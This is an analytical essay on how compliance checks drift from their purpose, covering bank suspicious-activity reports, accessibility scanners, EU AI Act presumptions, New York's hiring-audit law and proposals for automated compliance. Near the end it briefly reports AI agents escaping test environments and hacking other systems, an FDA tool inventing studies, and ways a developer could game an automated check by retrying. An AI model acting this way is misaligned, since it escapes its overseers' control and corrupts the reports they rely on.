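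The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, collected figures from 19 institutions in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 the institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among those that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. At these rates, 10,000 alerts would produce 400 reports, and law enforcement would follow up on about 16.

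The 4% figure, which banks like to quote because it makes the system look wasteful, probably understates how useful the reports are, since an investigator can read one in the database without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020, and more than 72% said they had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act in investigations between 2015 and 2018. That figure also covers reports of large cash transactions. A database can be valuable to most investigators even if nobody opens most of its entries.

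The number of suspicious activity reports has kept growing. FinCEN received about 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023, or more than 12,000 a day. Some came from casinos, money transmitters and other businesses.

Incentives explain much of this. The law protects a bank from being sued by a customer it reports, so an unnecessary report costs it little more than the analyst's pay, while a missed report can contribute to a large penalty. Suppose a doubtful report costs $200 to write, and not filing it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of adding $10 million to a fine. The expected cost of not filing is $1,000, so the bank files even if the analyst thinks the customer is almost certainly innocent.

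In Előd Takáts's model in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), a bank knows things about its customers that the government doesn't, and its reports are useful because they tell investigators which transactions to look at first. As fines for missed laundering rise, the bank reports more and more transactions that it considers harmless. In the extreme case it reports everything, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. He also noted that American reports had multiplied while money laundering prosecutions fell, which fits the theory, though prosecutions can fall for many reasons.

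Banks that file too many reports are still practicing substitution, because the duty is meant to help catch criminals and the bank's effort goes into being able to show an examiner that it filed. AI agents could make this worse by writing reports cheaply. If the cost of a report drops from $200 to $2, the bank in the example should file whenever the chance of trouble exceeds 1 in 5 million. Agents that read reports for the police would reduce the damage, since the model depends on investigators having too little time. But they couldn't recover the analyst's private opinion that a customer was harmless unless the bank recorded it.

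### Payments that no scenario covered

A bank can file many reports and still fail to monitor most of its transaction volume. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program and to commit money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the Justice Department, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, worth about $18.3 trillion. This included most checks and all domestic transfers through the network that handles payroll and bill payments. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts.

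The software missed these payments because the bank hadn't set it to check them. Executives had also held down spending on compliance. This was a failure of management, and people inside the bank knew about the gaps, so it is a poor example of unintended drift. It does show that the number of alerts is a weak measure of a bank's monitoring, since an analyst could have cleared every alert on time and still have covered only the remaining 8%.

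Banks would miss some laundering whatever their budgets. Each bank sees mainly its own accounts, so a launderer who makes one deposit at each of three banks may never trigger a scenario that requires three deposits. Someone who knows the scenarios can also keep transactions just outside their limits. An AI agent that reads a customer's whole history at a bank would be harder to evade than a fixed dollar range, but it would still see mainly that bank's accounts.

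### Treasury asks for effectiveness

Congress tried to redirect banks' effort with the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which calls for programs that put more attention and resources into higher-risk customers than lower-risk ones. In July 2024, FinCEN proposed a rule that would require programs to be "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed". Banks complained that it would add paperwork without removing any.

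In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports. The agencies said that a transaction close to the $10,000 cash limit isn't by itself enough to require a report, and that banks don't have to document a decision not to file one. Many banks had been documenting these decisions to protect themselves from examiners, so the answers relieved them of a duty that existed mainly in practice.

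In April 2026, FinCEN replaced its 2024 proposal with one that puts effectiveness ahead of technical compliance. Under the new proposal, a bank that has set up its program properly would generally face enforcement only for significant or systemic failures in running it, not for isolated mistakes.

In Takáts's model this should help, because a bank that no longer fears a fine for one missed transaction has less reason to report harmless ones. In the earlier example, cutting the expected cost of not reporting from $1,000 to $100 would mean the doubtful report was no longer worth filing. Analysts could spend the time saved on customers who worry them.

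An examiner can judge whether a program is properly set up from documents such as a risk assessment, a training plan and a list of scenarios. Edelman found that judges accepted these structures too readily, so a bank with an excellent plan and poor monitoring might get more protection than it deserves. How much more depends on how regulators interpret "significant or systemic". Leaving 92% of transactions unmonitored would surely qualify, but a scenario that misses one kind of fraud might not.

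Regulators can't see the laundering that a bank missed, so they might measure its effectiveness by how often investigators use its reports. But that would reward banks for reporting the crimes that police already pursue. Better feedback would still help banks that want to write fewer, better reports. The Government Accountability Office found in 2019 that agencies didn't regularly tell financial institutions how useful their reports were.

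### What an accessibility scanner can find

Web developers can measure what their software misses much more easily than banks can, because they can build a page with known faults, run a scanner on it and count the faults it misses.

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 prohibits businesses that serve the public from discriminating against disabled people. It doesn't mention websites, and the Justice Department has never set a technical standard for private companies' sites. In practice, lawyers and companies use the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which an international standards body publishes. Version 2.1 contains 50 testable requirements at the level most organizations aim for. One requires text alternatives for images so that screen-reader software, which reads pages aloud to blind people, can describe them.

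An ordinary scanner can detect whether a product photo has a text alternative, but not whether the text is correct, so a photo of a red winter coat passes even if its description says "blue shoes".

In 2017, Britain's Government Digital Service built a web page with more than 140 deliberate accessibility barriers and ran ten automated tools on it. The best tool found about 40% of the barriers, and 29% were missed by all ten. In 2021, Deque, which makes a widely used scanner, reported that automated tests had found 57% of nearly 300,000 problems across more than 2,000 audits.

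The two results are compatible because the British page contained mostly distinct barriers, whereas Deque counted every occurrence of a problem on real websites, where easily detected faults such as faint text recur often. Deque's method is better for estimating how much repair work a scanner can identify, but less useful for judging whether people can use the site. Suppose an online shop has 57 faint labels and a checkout button that works only with a mouse. A scanner that finds the labels but misses the button has caught 98% of the problems, yet a blind customer who navigates by keyboard still can't buy anything.

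In *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score* (2019), the developer Manuel Matuzović describes making a web page that shut out people using keyboards, screen readers and other means. The page still scored 100 out of 100 for accessibility in Lighthouse, Google's free tool for grading web pages. His demonstration proves that a page can get a perfect accessibility score and be completely inaccessible, though it doesn't suggest that real companies build such pages.

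WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, scanned the home pages of a million popular websites in 2025 and found detectable accessibility failures on 94.8% of them, with an average of 51 per page. Fixing these failures would help disabled visitors, since problems such as faint text are real obstacles. Drift becomes a problem later, when a company fixes what the scanner finds and then stops. The Justice Department warned in 2022 guidance that a clean automated report doesn't necessarily mean that everything on a site is accessible.

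These detection rates come from older tools that apply fixed rules to a page's code. A current AI model can detect that a photo labeled as shoes shows a coat, and an agent can try to complete a purchase using only the keyboard. These abilities should raise the share of barriers that machines find. Researchers would need to check any improvement against disabled people's own experience, because an agent may get past a confusing menu that stops a tired person using a screen reader.

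### One line of code

Some vendors went further and promised to repair websites automatically. accessiBe sold accessWidget, which a business installs by adding a short piece of code to its site. The code changes how each page behaves in the visitor's browser, for example by adding AI-generated labels and image descriptions.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against the company in January 2025. According to its complaint, accessiBe claimed that the product could make any website conform to the guidelines, but the product failed to do so for basic components such as menus, headings, tables and images. The FTC also alleged that the company had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC made the order final in April. The company may no longer claim that its automated products can make any website conform unless it has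 evidence.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the facts. It concerned false advertising and left open whether a business that installs such a widget has met its own duty under disability law. The FTC's approach is still useful because it puts the burden on the vendor. Unlike a shop owner with three employees, a company that sells a widget to thousands of shops can test whether it labels menus correctly.

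Shop owners who relied on a widget for legal protection often didn't get it. UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, counted more than 1,000 American lawsuits in 2024 against companies that had a widget on their site, about a quarter of the digital accessibility suits it tracked. The count shows that a widget doesn't stop disabled customers and their lawyers from suing, though not that widgets attract lawsuits or make sites worse, since it leaves out how many companies use them without being sued. Those customers and lawyers are an outside check that SOC 2 mostly lacks, because customers notice immediately when they can't use a website but may never find out that their data is badly protected.

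### What compliance staff say about AI

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many compliance teams now accept AI output without the kind of scrutiny that caught these problems. NAEM, an association for environment, health and safety managers, found in *The State of AI In EHS & Sustainability* (2026) that 94% of organizations in that field use AI tools, up from 5% a few years earlier. The report is based on only 109 companies and 12 interviews, so the exact percentage matters less than the size of the change. Tucker (2026), in *Why AI Summaries Are Not Enough for EPA and OSHA Regulatory Compliance*, lists summarizing regulations among the most common uses.

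Trust in AI has grown too. In a March 2026 survey of 1,008 safety professionals by the software company VelocityEHS, 70% said they trusted AI-generated insights to inform their decisions (*AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption*, The Safety Mag). However, Hodge (2026) reports in *Compliance spend on AI rising, but fears about accuracy, reliability remain* that many organizations are wary of AI's accuracy even as they spend more on it for compliance.

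Wariness doesn't always lead to checking. Another survey, of legal, compliance, safety and sustainability staff at multinational companies, found that 40% of compliance teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review (Wright 2026, *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it*). Companies also skip their own procedures when they adopt AI. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organization had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*).

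Teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that don't, according to Hodge (2026) in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*. Regulators may well be punishing mistakes made by unchecked AI, but a survey can produce the same ratio even when checking makes no difference to the risk of a fine.

Suppose there are 200 companies, half heavily regulated and half lightly regulated. A heavily regulated company has a 60% chance of having been fined and a lightly regulated one has a 10% chance, whether or not anyone checks the AI's work. Heavily regulated companies have more rules to read and less time per rule, so more of them skip the checks.

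| Companies | Number | Fined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavily regulated, skip checks | 80 | 48 |
| Lightly regulated, skip checks | 10 | 1 |
| Heavily regulated, check | 20 | 12 |
| Lightly regulated, check | 90 | 9 |

Of the 90 companies that skip checks, 49 (54%) have been fined, compared with 21 (19%) of the 110 that check. Companies that skip checks are 2.9 times as likely to have been fined, even though checking has no effect in this example. The overall rate of 35% is close to the 32.8% of respondents who reported past fines or penalties in a separate survey by Regology, a compliance software vendor, so the example doesn't depend on unusual numbers.

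Timing is another problem. A company may have paid its fine in 2022 and started using AI in 2025, in which case the AI can't have caused the fine. The fine may even have led the company to buy the AI, if managers wanted to keep up with regulations they had missed. Candor could also play a part, since a respondent who admits that the team skips checks may be more willing to admit to a fine.

The ratio could also be too low, because fines depend on what regulators notice. A company whose unchecked AI misreads a rule may go years without an inspection. If the regulator uses the same kind of software, it may never notice the error, and the company will report a clean record.

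A company could get a better answer from its own files. It could have the AI answer 400 regulatory questions and send a random half of the answers to an expert for review before anyone acts on them. Later, a second expert, who doesn't know which answers the first expert reviewed, could count the errors in what the company did. Errors are probably common enough to compare in a test of that size, but fines are too rare.

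## When regulators accept a machine's test as proof of compliance

A company can learn from better internal records how often its AI is wrong, but not what an official will accept. Accountants and the US Treasury have resisted treating a pass on a machine's test as proof of compliance. Other authorities have decided in advance how much weight to give a pass, and some give it much more than others.

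| What the authority does with a pass | What that would mean for the lender |
| --- | --- |
| Admits it as evidence | A judge considers the dashboard along with everything else |
| Inspects or punishes less | The examiner comes every three years instead of every year |
| Presumes compliance | The lender has complied unless somebody shows otherwise |
| Rewrites the rule to fit the check | The law requires a dated review record and no longer says "appropriate" |

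An authority gives up least in the first row and most in the last. In every row, it also matters whether the authority can still investigate a firm that passes and whether it ever does so.

### Computer evidence in the Post Office cases

The right to dispute a machine's output in court may not be enough to protect people from its errors. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, which showed money missing from their branches. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in the software could create false shortfalls.

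English law once required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it didn't. Defendants were allowed to present such evidence, but the Post Office and its supplier held the error logs and often failed to disclose what they knew.

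Horizon kept accounts rather than testing compliance with a regulation, so the parallel is partial. But it shows how people can come to presume that a machine's evidence is correct without anyone deciding that the particular machine is reliable. A customer who sued the lender over a leak would have the same difficulty, because the lender and its vendor would hold the access logs that might prove the dashboard wrong.

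### Credit for good security practices

Since 2021, a federal law has required the US Department of Health and Human Services to consider whether a hospital or insurer had recognized security practices in place for the previous twelve months. If so, the department may reduce a fine or end an audit early. The department has said that written policies aren't enough and that the organization must show it uses the practices.

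That condition preserves the department's power to check whether the paperwork matches actual practice. Compliance software suits the twelve-month requirement well, since it can record every night whether each laptop was encrypted. It is less useful for practices such as training staff to recognize fraud, because a full attendance record is weak evidence of what anyone learned.

Ohio went further in 2018 by giving a company sued over a data breach a defense against certain claims if its security program "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. The company has to prove that it conformed, so the defense is weaker than a presumption in its favor. But a successful defense ends the claim, whereas the federal law only reduces the penalty. A judge deciding what "reasonably conforms" means could examine how the program worked or, like many judges in employment cases, could accept the program's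 existence as enough.

### Presumptions under the EU AI Act

The European Union creates presumptions openly. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that evaluates people's creditworthiness, and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. European standards bodies write technical standards to fill in the details. A standard gains its special legal effect, and counts as a *harmonized standard*, only once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

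Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system built to such a standard is presumed to meet the act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". If no suitable standard exists, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which have the same effect under Article 41.

The first of these presumptions is very recent. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the standards bodies adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard, in July 2026, and that it became applicable as a harmonized standard on October 14. A quality management system is a developer's set of procedures for designing and testing its product, managing data and handling incidents. Software can check fairly easily whether those procedures exist and whether staff have signed the records.

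If the lender buys a credit-scoring system from a developer that follows EN 18286, the law will presume that the developer has proper quality management. The presumption won't cover the accuracy of the scores or the suitability of the training data, which are separate requirements. The phrase "to the extent" keeps the presumption narrow in law, but a busy buyer may still take the standard's name on a brochure as a guarantee of the whole product.

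The presumption also concerns a duty that does not apply yet, so nobody can have tested it in an enforcement case under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and those rules now start on December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and on August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products.

Once the rules apply, authorities will be able to look beyond a system's proof of compliance. The act lets them investigate a high-risk system that seems dangerous, and it lists shortcomings in a harmonized standard among the possible causes of a violation. They can even order changes to a system that complies with the act but still presents a risk. But most developers of standalone high-risk systems will assess their own conformity without an outside body, so an authority may hear of a problem only after somebody complains.

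Many companies had hoped to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023, as a shortcut to compliance, but the Commission refused. The EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard wasn't fully aligned with the act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, on the blog adamleonsmith. European bodies therefore wrote EN 18286. This counts against the idea that authorities simply adopt existing industry practice.

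Outsiders have a harder time seeing how the replacement standards take shape. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about the process. Unlike the regulators Bamberger worried about, the Commission can see the finished standards and decide whether to cite them, but the public may learn little about which interpretations the drafters rejected.

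### The code for general-purpose models

No harmonized standard exists yet for the most capable general-purpose models. Until one does, Article 55 of the AI Act lets their developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Article 56 requires the AI Office and a board of national representatives to assess whether a code covers the relevant duties and to publish their view.

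Following a code is weaker proof of compliance than following a harmonized standard. The consulting firm Deloitte notes that adherence to a code isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In practice, it mostly earns lighter treatment. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments under the code, and the act requires it to take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

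Commitment 8 of the code shows how a broad duty turns into a list. It covers who at a developer is responsible for managing severe risks. Its three measures require the developer to assign four kinds of responsibility, give the people responsible enough resources and promote "a healthy risk culture". DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital policy department, interprets all three and gives priorities for each. It provides a detailed checklist only for the first, on the grounds that this measure needs the most clarification.

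The choice is sensible, and the report addresses the purpose of each measure as well as its wording. But while an AI agent could confirm in seconds that four names appear beside four responsibilities, no comparable test exists for a healthy risk culture, which presumably determines whether those four people speak up. A developer short of time will be tempted to do only the checklist.

So far the Commission has continued to scrutinize companies that signed the code. It began to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and the Commission has since questioned both about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked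 other systems.

These incidents were spectacular and the companies made them public themselves, so the Commission had reason to ask questions even if it trusted the companies' documents. A better test would be whether it examines a signatory whose documents look complete and that nobody has complained about.

### Hiring bias as a published ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to the last row of the table because it centers a legal duty on one calculation. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must report an *impact ratio* for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two.

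For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 180 of 600 men and 90 of 400 women, the rates are 30% and 22.5%, and the women's impact ratio is

22.5 / 30 = 0.75

As a rule of thumb, US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and comply with it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a low ratio might help an applicant who sues under them.

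For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. If the tool scores 500 men and 500 women and the employer interviews only the top 50, this comparison can hide a difference between men's and women's chances of getting an interview.

| | Men | Women | Women's ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | |
| Scores above the median | 250 | 250 | 1.00 |
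| Interviewed | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |

The employer publishes a perfect ratio of 1.00 without falsifying anything, although a man was four times as likely as a woman to get an interview. The required calculation uses a cutoff at the middle of the ranking, but the employer's cutoff for interviews is near the top. The ratios also leave out age and disability and don't show whether the scores predict job performance.

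Few employers have published even these figures. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt from it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

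Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.5 has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked in or studied this field and found that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed from employers and vendors.

The city kept the power to investigate but used it very little. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The state's auditors placed test calls to the city's help line, and 75% of the calls didn't reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

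This differs somewhat from the drift that legal scholars feared, because employers who could avoid publishing their ratios had little need to improve them. But the department's review resembles judicial deference in that it mostly accepted what companies had or hadn't posted. The gap between 1 and 17 may be somewhat smaller than it looks, since a potential case isn't a proven violation.

### Reporting rules that computers can run

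British regulators tried to remove the translation step. Banks send them large amounts of data under written instructions, and each bank pays staff to work out what the instructions mean. In November 2017, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England held a two-week workshop at which participants turned a small set of these instructions into code that could produce the report from a bank's data.

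The two agencies continued with pilots involving several large banks, and in 2020 they published an assessment of the approach's viability. They didn't replace their rulebooks with code, but the work fed into a broader program to improve data collection, which put more emphasis on common definitions and clearer instructions. Common definitions are necessary because the same code can't work across many banks unless they all mean the same thing by "mortgage".

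The approach is most useful where a rule is already a formula. The pilots worked with one such measure, a bank's core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, in which riskier loans count for more. A bank with £6 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 6%. If its internal model rates the same loans as 20% less risky, its risk-weighted assets fall to £80 billion and the ratio rises to 7.5%. Shared code would compute both ratios correctly, but a supervisor would still have to judge whether the loans had become safer or the model was rating them more leniently.

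The British regulators kept that job. A report produced by code gives them figures to examine, and a bank doesn't prove that it is sound by submitting those figures on time. This is the main difference from Local Law 144, which mainly requires publishing the figure.

A private version of the idea has lasted longer. ISDA, the trade association for derivatives dealers, has members agree on what reporting rules mean and then publishes their interpretation as code. Firms began using it for revised American rules in 2022, and ISDA later extended it to European and British ones. Regulators can read the code, so they can see the interpretation far more easily than one inside a vendor's product. The written rules remain the law, but if most large dealers run the same code, a regulator who thinks it is wrong will have to correct a whole industry at once, and may prefer to accept the industry's interpretation.

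### Safe harbors and automatability triggers

O'Keefe and Frazier compare their rebuttable presumption of compliance for firms that use an approved AI tool to the AI Act's codes of practice. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a code only sets out what a developer should do, while an approved tool would also decide whether the developer had done it.

They would require honest use and a tool that works in practice, and would prefer several competing vendors, mainly to keep prices down. The Post Office cases suggest another safeguard, which is that the presumption should apply only if the firm keeps the tool's inputs and earlier results and lets the regulator see them. Otherwise nobody could rebut it.

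They also propose *automatability triggers*, which would delay a law until machines can cheaply handle compliance with it. Their example is a ban on exporting certain AI models without authorization. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and that make it 50% likelier that an untrained person could engineer a pathogen, or 50% cheaper to do so. The ban would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system existed that

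- could tell whether a model was covered, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each
- was available to all affected firms on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation
- produced a summary that a person could easily interpret and review.

The figures are placeholders that lawmakers could change, but they show what such a law would depend on. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, a regulator would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see it catch every one, because

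0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

There may not be 300 such models, and human experts currently need a long time to establish that even one of them helps people make pathogens. The trigger could therefore stay unmet long after a good tool existed. Or the Secretary could accept a test on artificial cases, which might be easier for the tool than real ones.

A 1% miss rate also offers less protection if developers can retry. If each altered version of a dangerous model had an independent 1% chance of passing, a developer would have an even chance of getting at least one pass in 69 attempts, at a cost of $690,000. Versions of the same model would resemble each other, so the tool would probably catch most of them for the same reason, and the developer could need many more attempts. But a developer who learned from each failure could need far fewer. Requiring firms to report every evaluation, not just the last one,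 would reveal the retries.

In Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of their argument, O'Keefe and Frazier concede that nothing in the sample text forces the Secretary to decide, so an administration opposed to regulation could wait. They also accept that a dangerous capability might arrive before the tool that detects it. They reply that AI too weak to automate compliance will probably also be less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability.

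The EU considered something similar. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, describes an earlier plan to start the high-risk rules after standards became available, and no later than December 2, 2027 for standalone systems. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, but according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they delayed the rules partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines first.

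A latest date would solve the problem of the reluctant Secretary. In the European case, waiting also means that people who apply for credit will get the act's high-risk protections sixteen months later than planned. Any trigger also gives lawmakers a reason to prefer duties that a tool can verify. If a law required developers to "take appropriate care", a tool checking compliance might never reach a 1% error rate, because experts would disagree about more than 1% of the cases.

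### Licensed private regulators

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) starts from the problem that governments don't know enough about AI to write detailed rules. Some try anyway, and she cites a 2024 draft standard in China that required a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly". A developer can train a model on similar questions, which makes the score a poor measure of how the model answers other people. More often, she argues, governments leave the details to industry, which also lets industry decide how much risk the public should bear.

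Her alternative, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a market of licensed private regulators. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would compete to work out what companies must do to achieve it, and each company would have to sign up with one of them. The government would consider a company in good standing if its private regulator did.

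Hadfield's proposal is a strong form of adoption, since the government would accept a pass issued by a private regulator. But the government would still check the private regulators. It would measure whether each one's customers achieved the required outcome, and could suspend the license of a regulator whose customers didn't. Because there would be several private regulators, suspending one wouldn't leave the industry unregulated.

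For hiring software, she suggests an outcome in which the tool causes no disparity that would violate federal discrimination law "if litigated fully and fairly". That is much closer to the purpose of the law than a ratio at the median, but much harder to measure, because few cases are litigated fully. She also mentions choosing one statistical measure of bias and setting a limit on it, which would be simpler but would bring back the weaknesses of Local Law 144.

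FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms, is the nearest existing model. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its rules and oversees how it enforces them. But FINRA has no competitors, and the SEC doesn't judge it by outcomes. So it shows that a government can supervise a private regulator, but not what happens when private regulators compete for customers.

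That competition is worrying because auditors in Gujarat wrote false reports even though they could lose their certification. Hadfield answers that a private regulator that fails to do its job loses its whole market, which limits how lenient it can be. If, for example, leniency attracts customers worth an extra $2 million a year in profit, and losing the license would cost $50 million in future profits, leniency pays whenever the yearly chance of losing the license is below 4%. The auditors in Gujarat must have thought their own chance of losing certification was very small.

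Hadfield says her model depends on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators. She expects this to be easier than regulating AI developers directly, because there would be fewer private regulators, they would have to share data as a condition of their licenses, and each would want to expose rivals that cheat. She argues that industry would probably be no more likely to capture private regulators than public ones, and perhaps less likely. Her argument is plausible where the outcome is visible, as with car accidents. It is less convincing for rare disasters such as an engineered pandemic, because a bad private regulator could have a clean record for years.

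She would also make it easy for companies to move their data from one private regulator to another. The market can't work without this, but it also helps companies seek out lenient regulators. Random re-checks by the government, which worked well as part of the Gujarat reforms, would reduce that danger while preserving competition.

### AI agents on the regulator's side

Regulators have begun to use AI to read what firms send them. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration made AI agents available to all its staff for multi-step work, including inspections, compliance and reviews of products before they reach the market. Use was voluntary, and the agency's scientists still decide whether to approve a drug. Some of them told CNN in summer 2025 that an earlier AI tool at the agency had invented studies.

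In January 2026, Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, began a six-state trial in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments before Medicare pays for them. The companies earn a share of the money they save, which gives them a reason to refuse too often. To limit this, a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. This requirement does less to catch requests that the software wrongly passes.

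These systems check coverage and product safety. There is little public evidence yet of a regulator closing a compliance case because an agent found nothing wrong. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is exploring the use of agents as a "first responder" that would find cases for people to examine.

If the regulator and the lender use similar models, the regulator's check may add less than it seems to. Suppose 240 of the lender's 2,000 accounts have access they don't need, and the lender's agent misses 10% of them, or 24. A regulator's agent that also misses 10%, but makes unrelated mistakes, would overlook only two or three of those 24. If it ran the same model on the same records, it might overlook nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) warns more generally that legal doctrine could become more centralized and brittle as AI agents take over interpreting and enforcing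 it.

O'Keefe and Frazier describe a closer connection, in which a firm's compliance agent asks the regulator's agent for guidance and gets an answer almost at once. They suggest that human regulators might never read the business information in these exchanges unless a dispute arose. Quick answers would help honest firms that don't know what "appropriate" requires, but they would also let a firm keep rewriting its access policy until the regulator's agent approved the wording. The regulator could limit this by counting the attempts, so that an examiner would know how many times a policy had failed before it passed.
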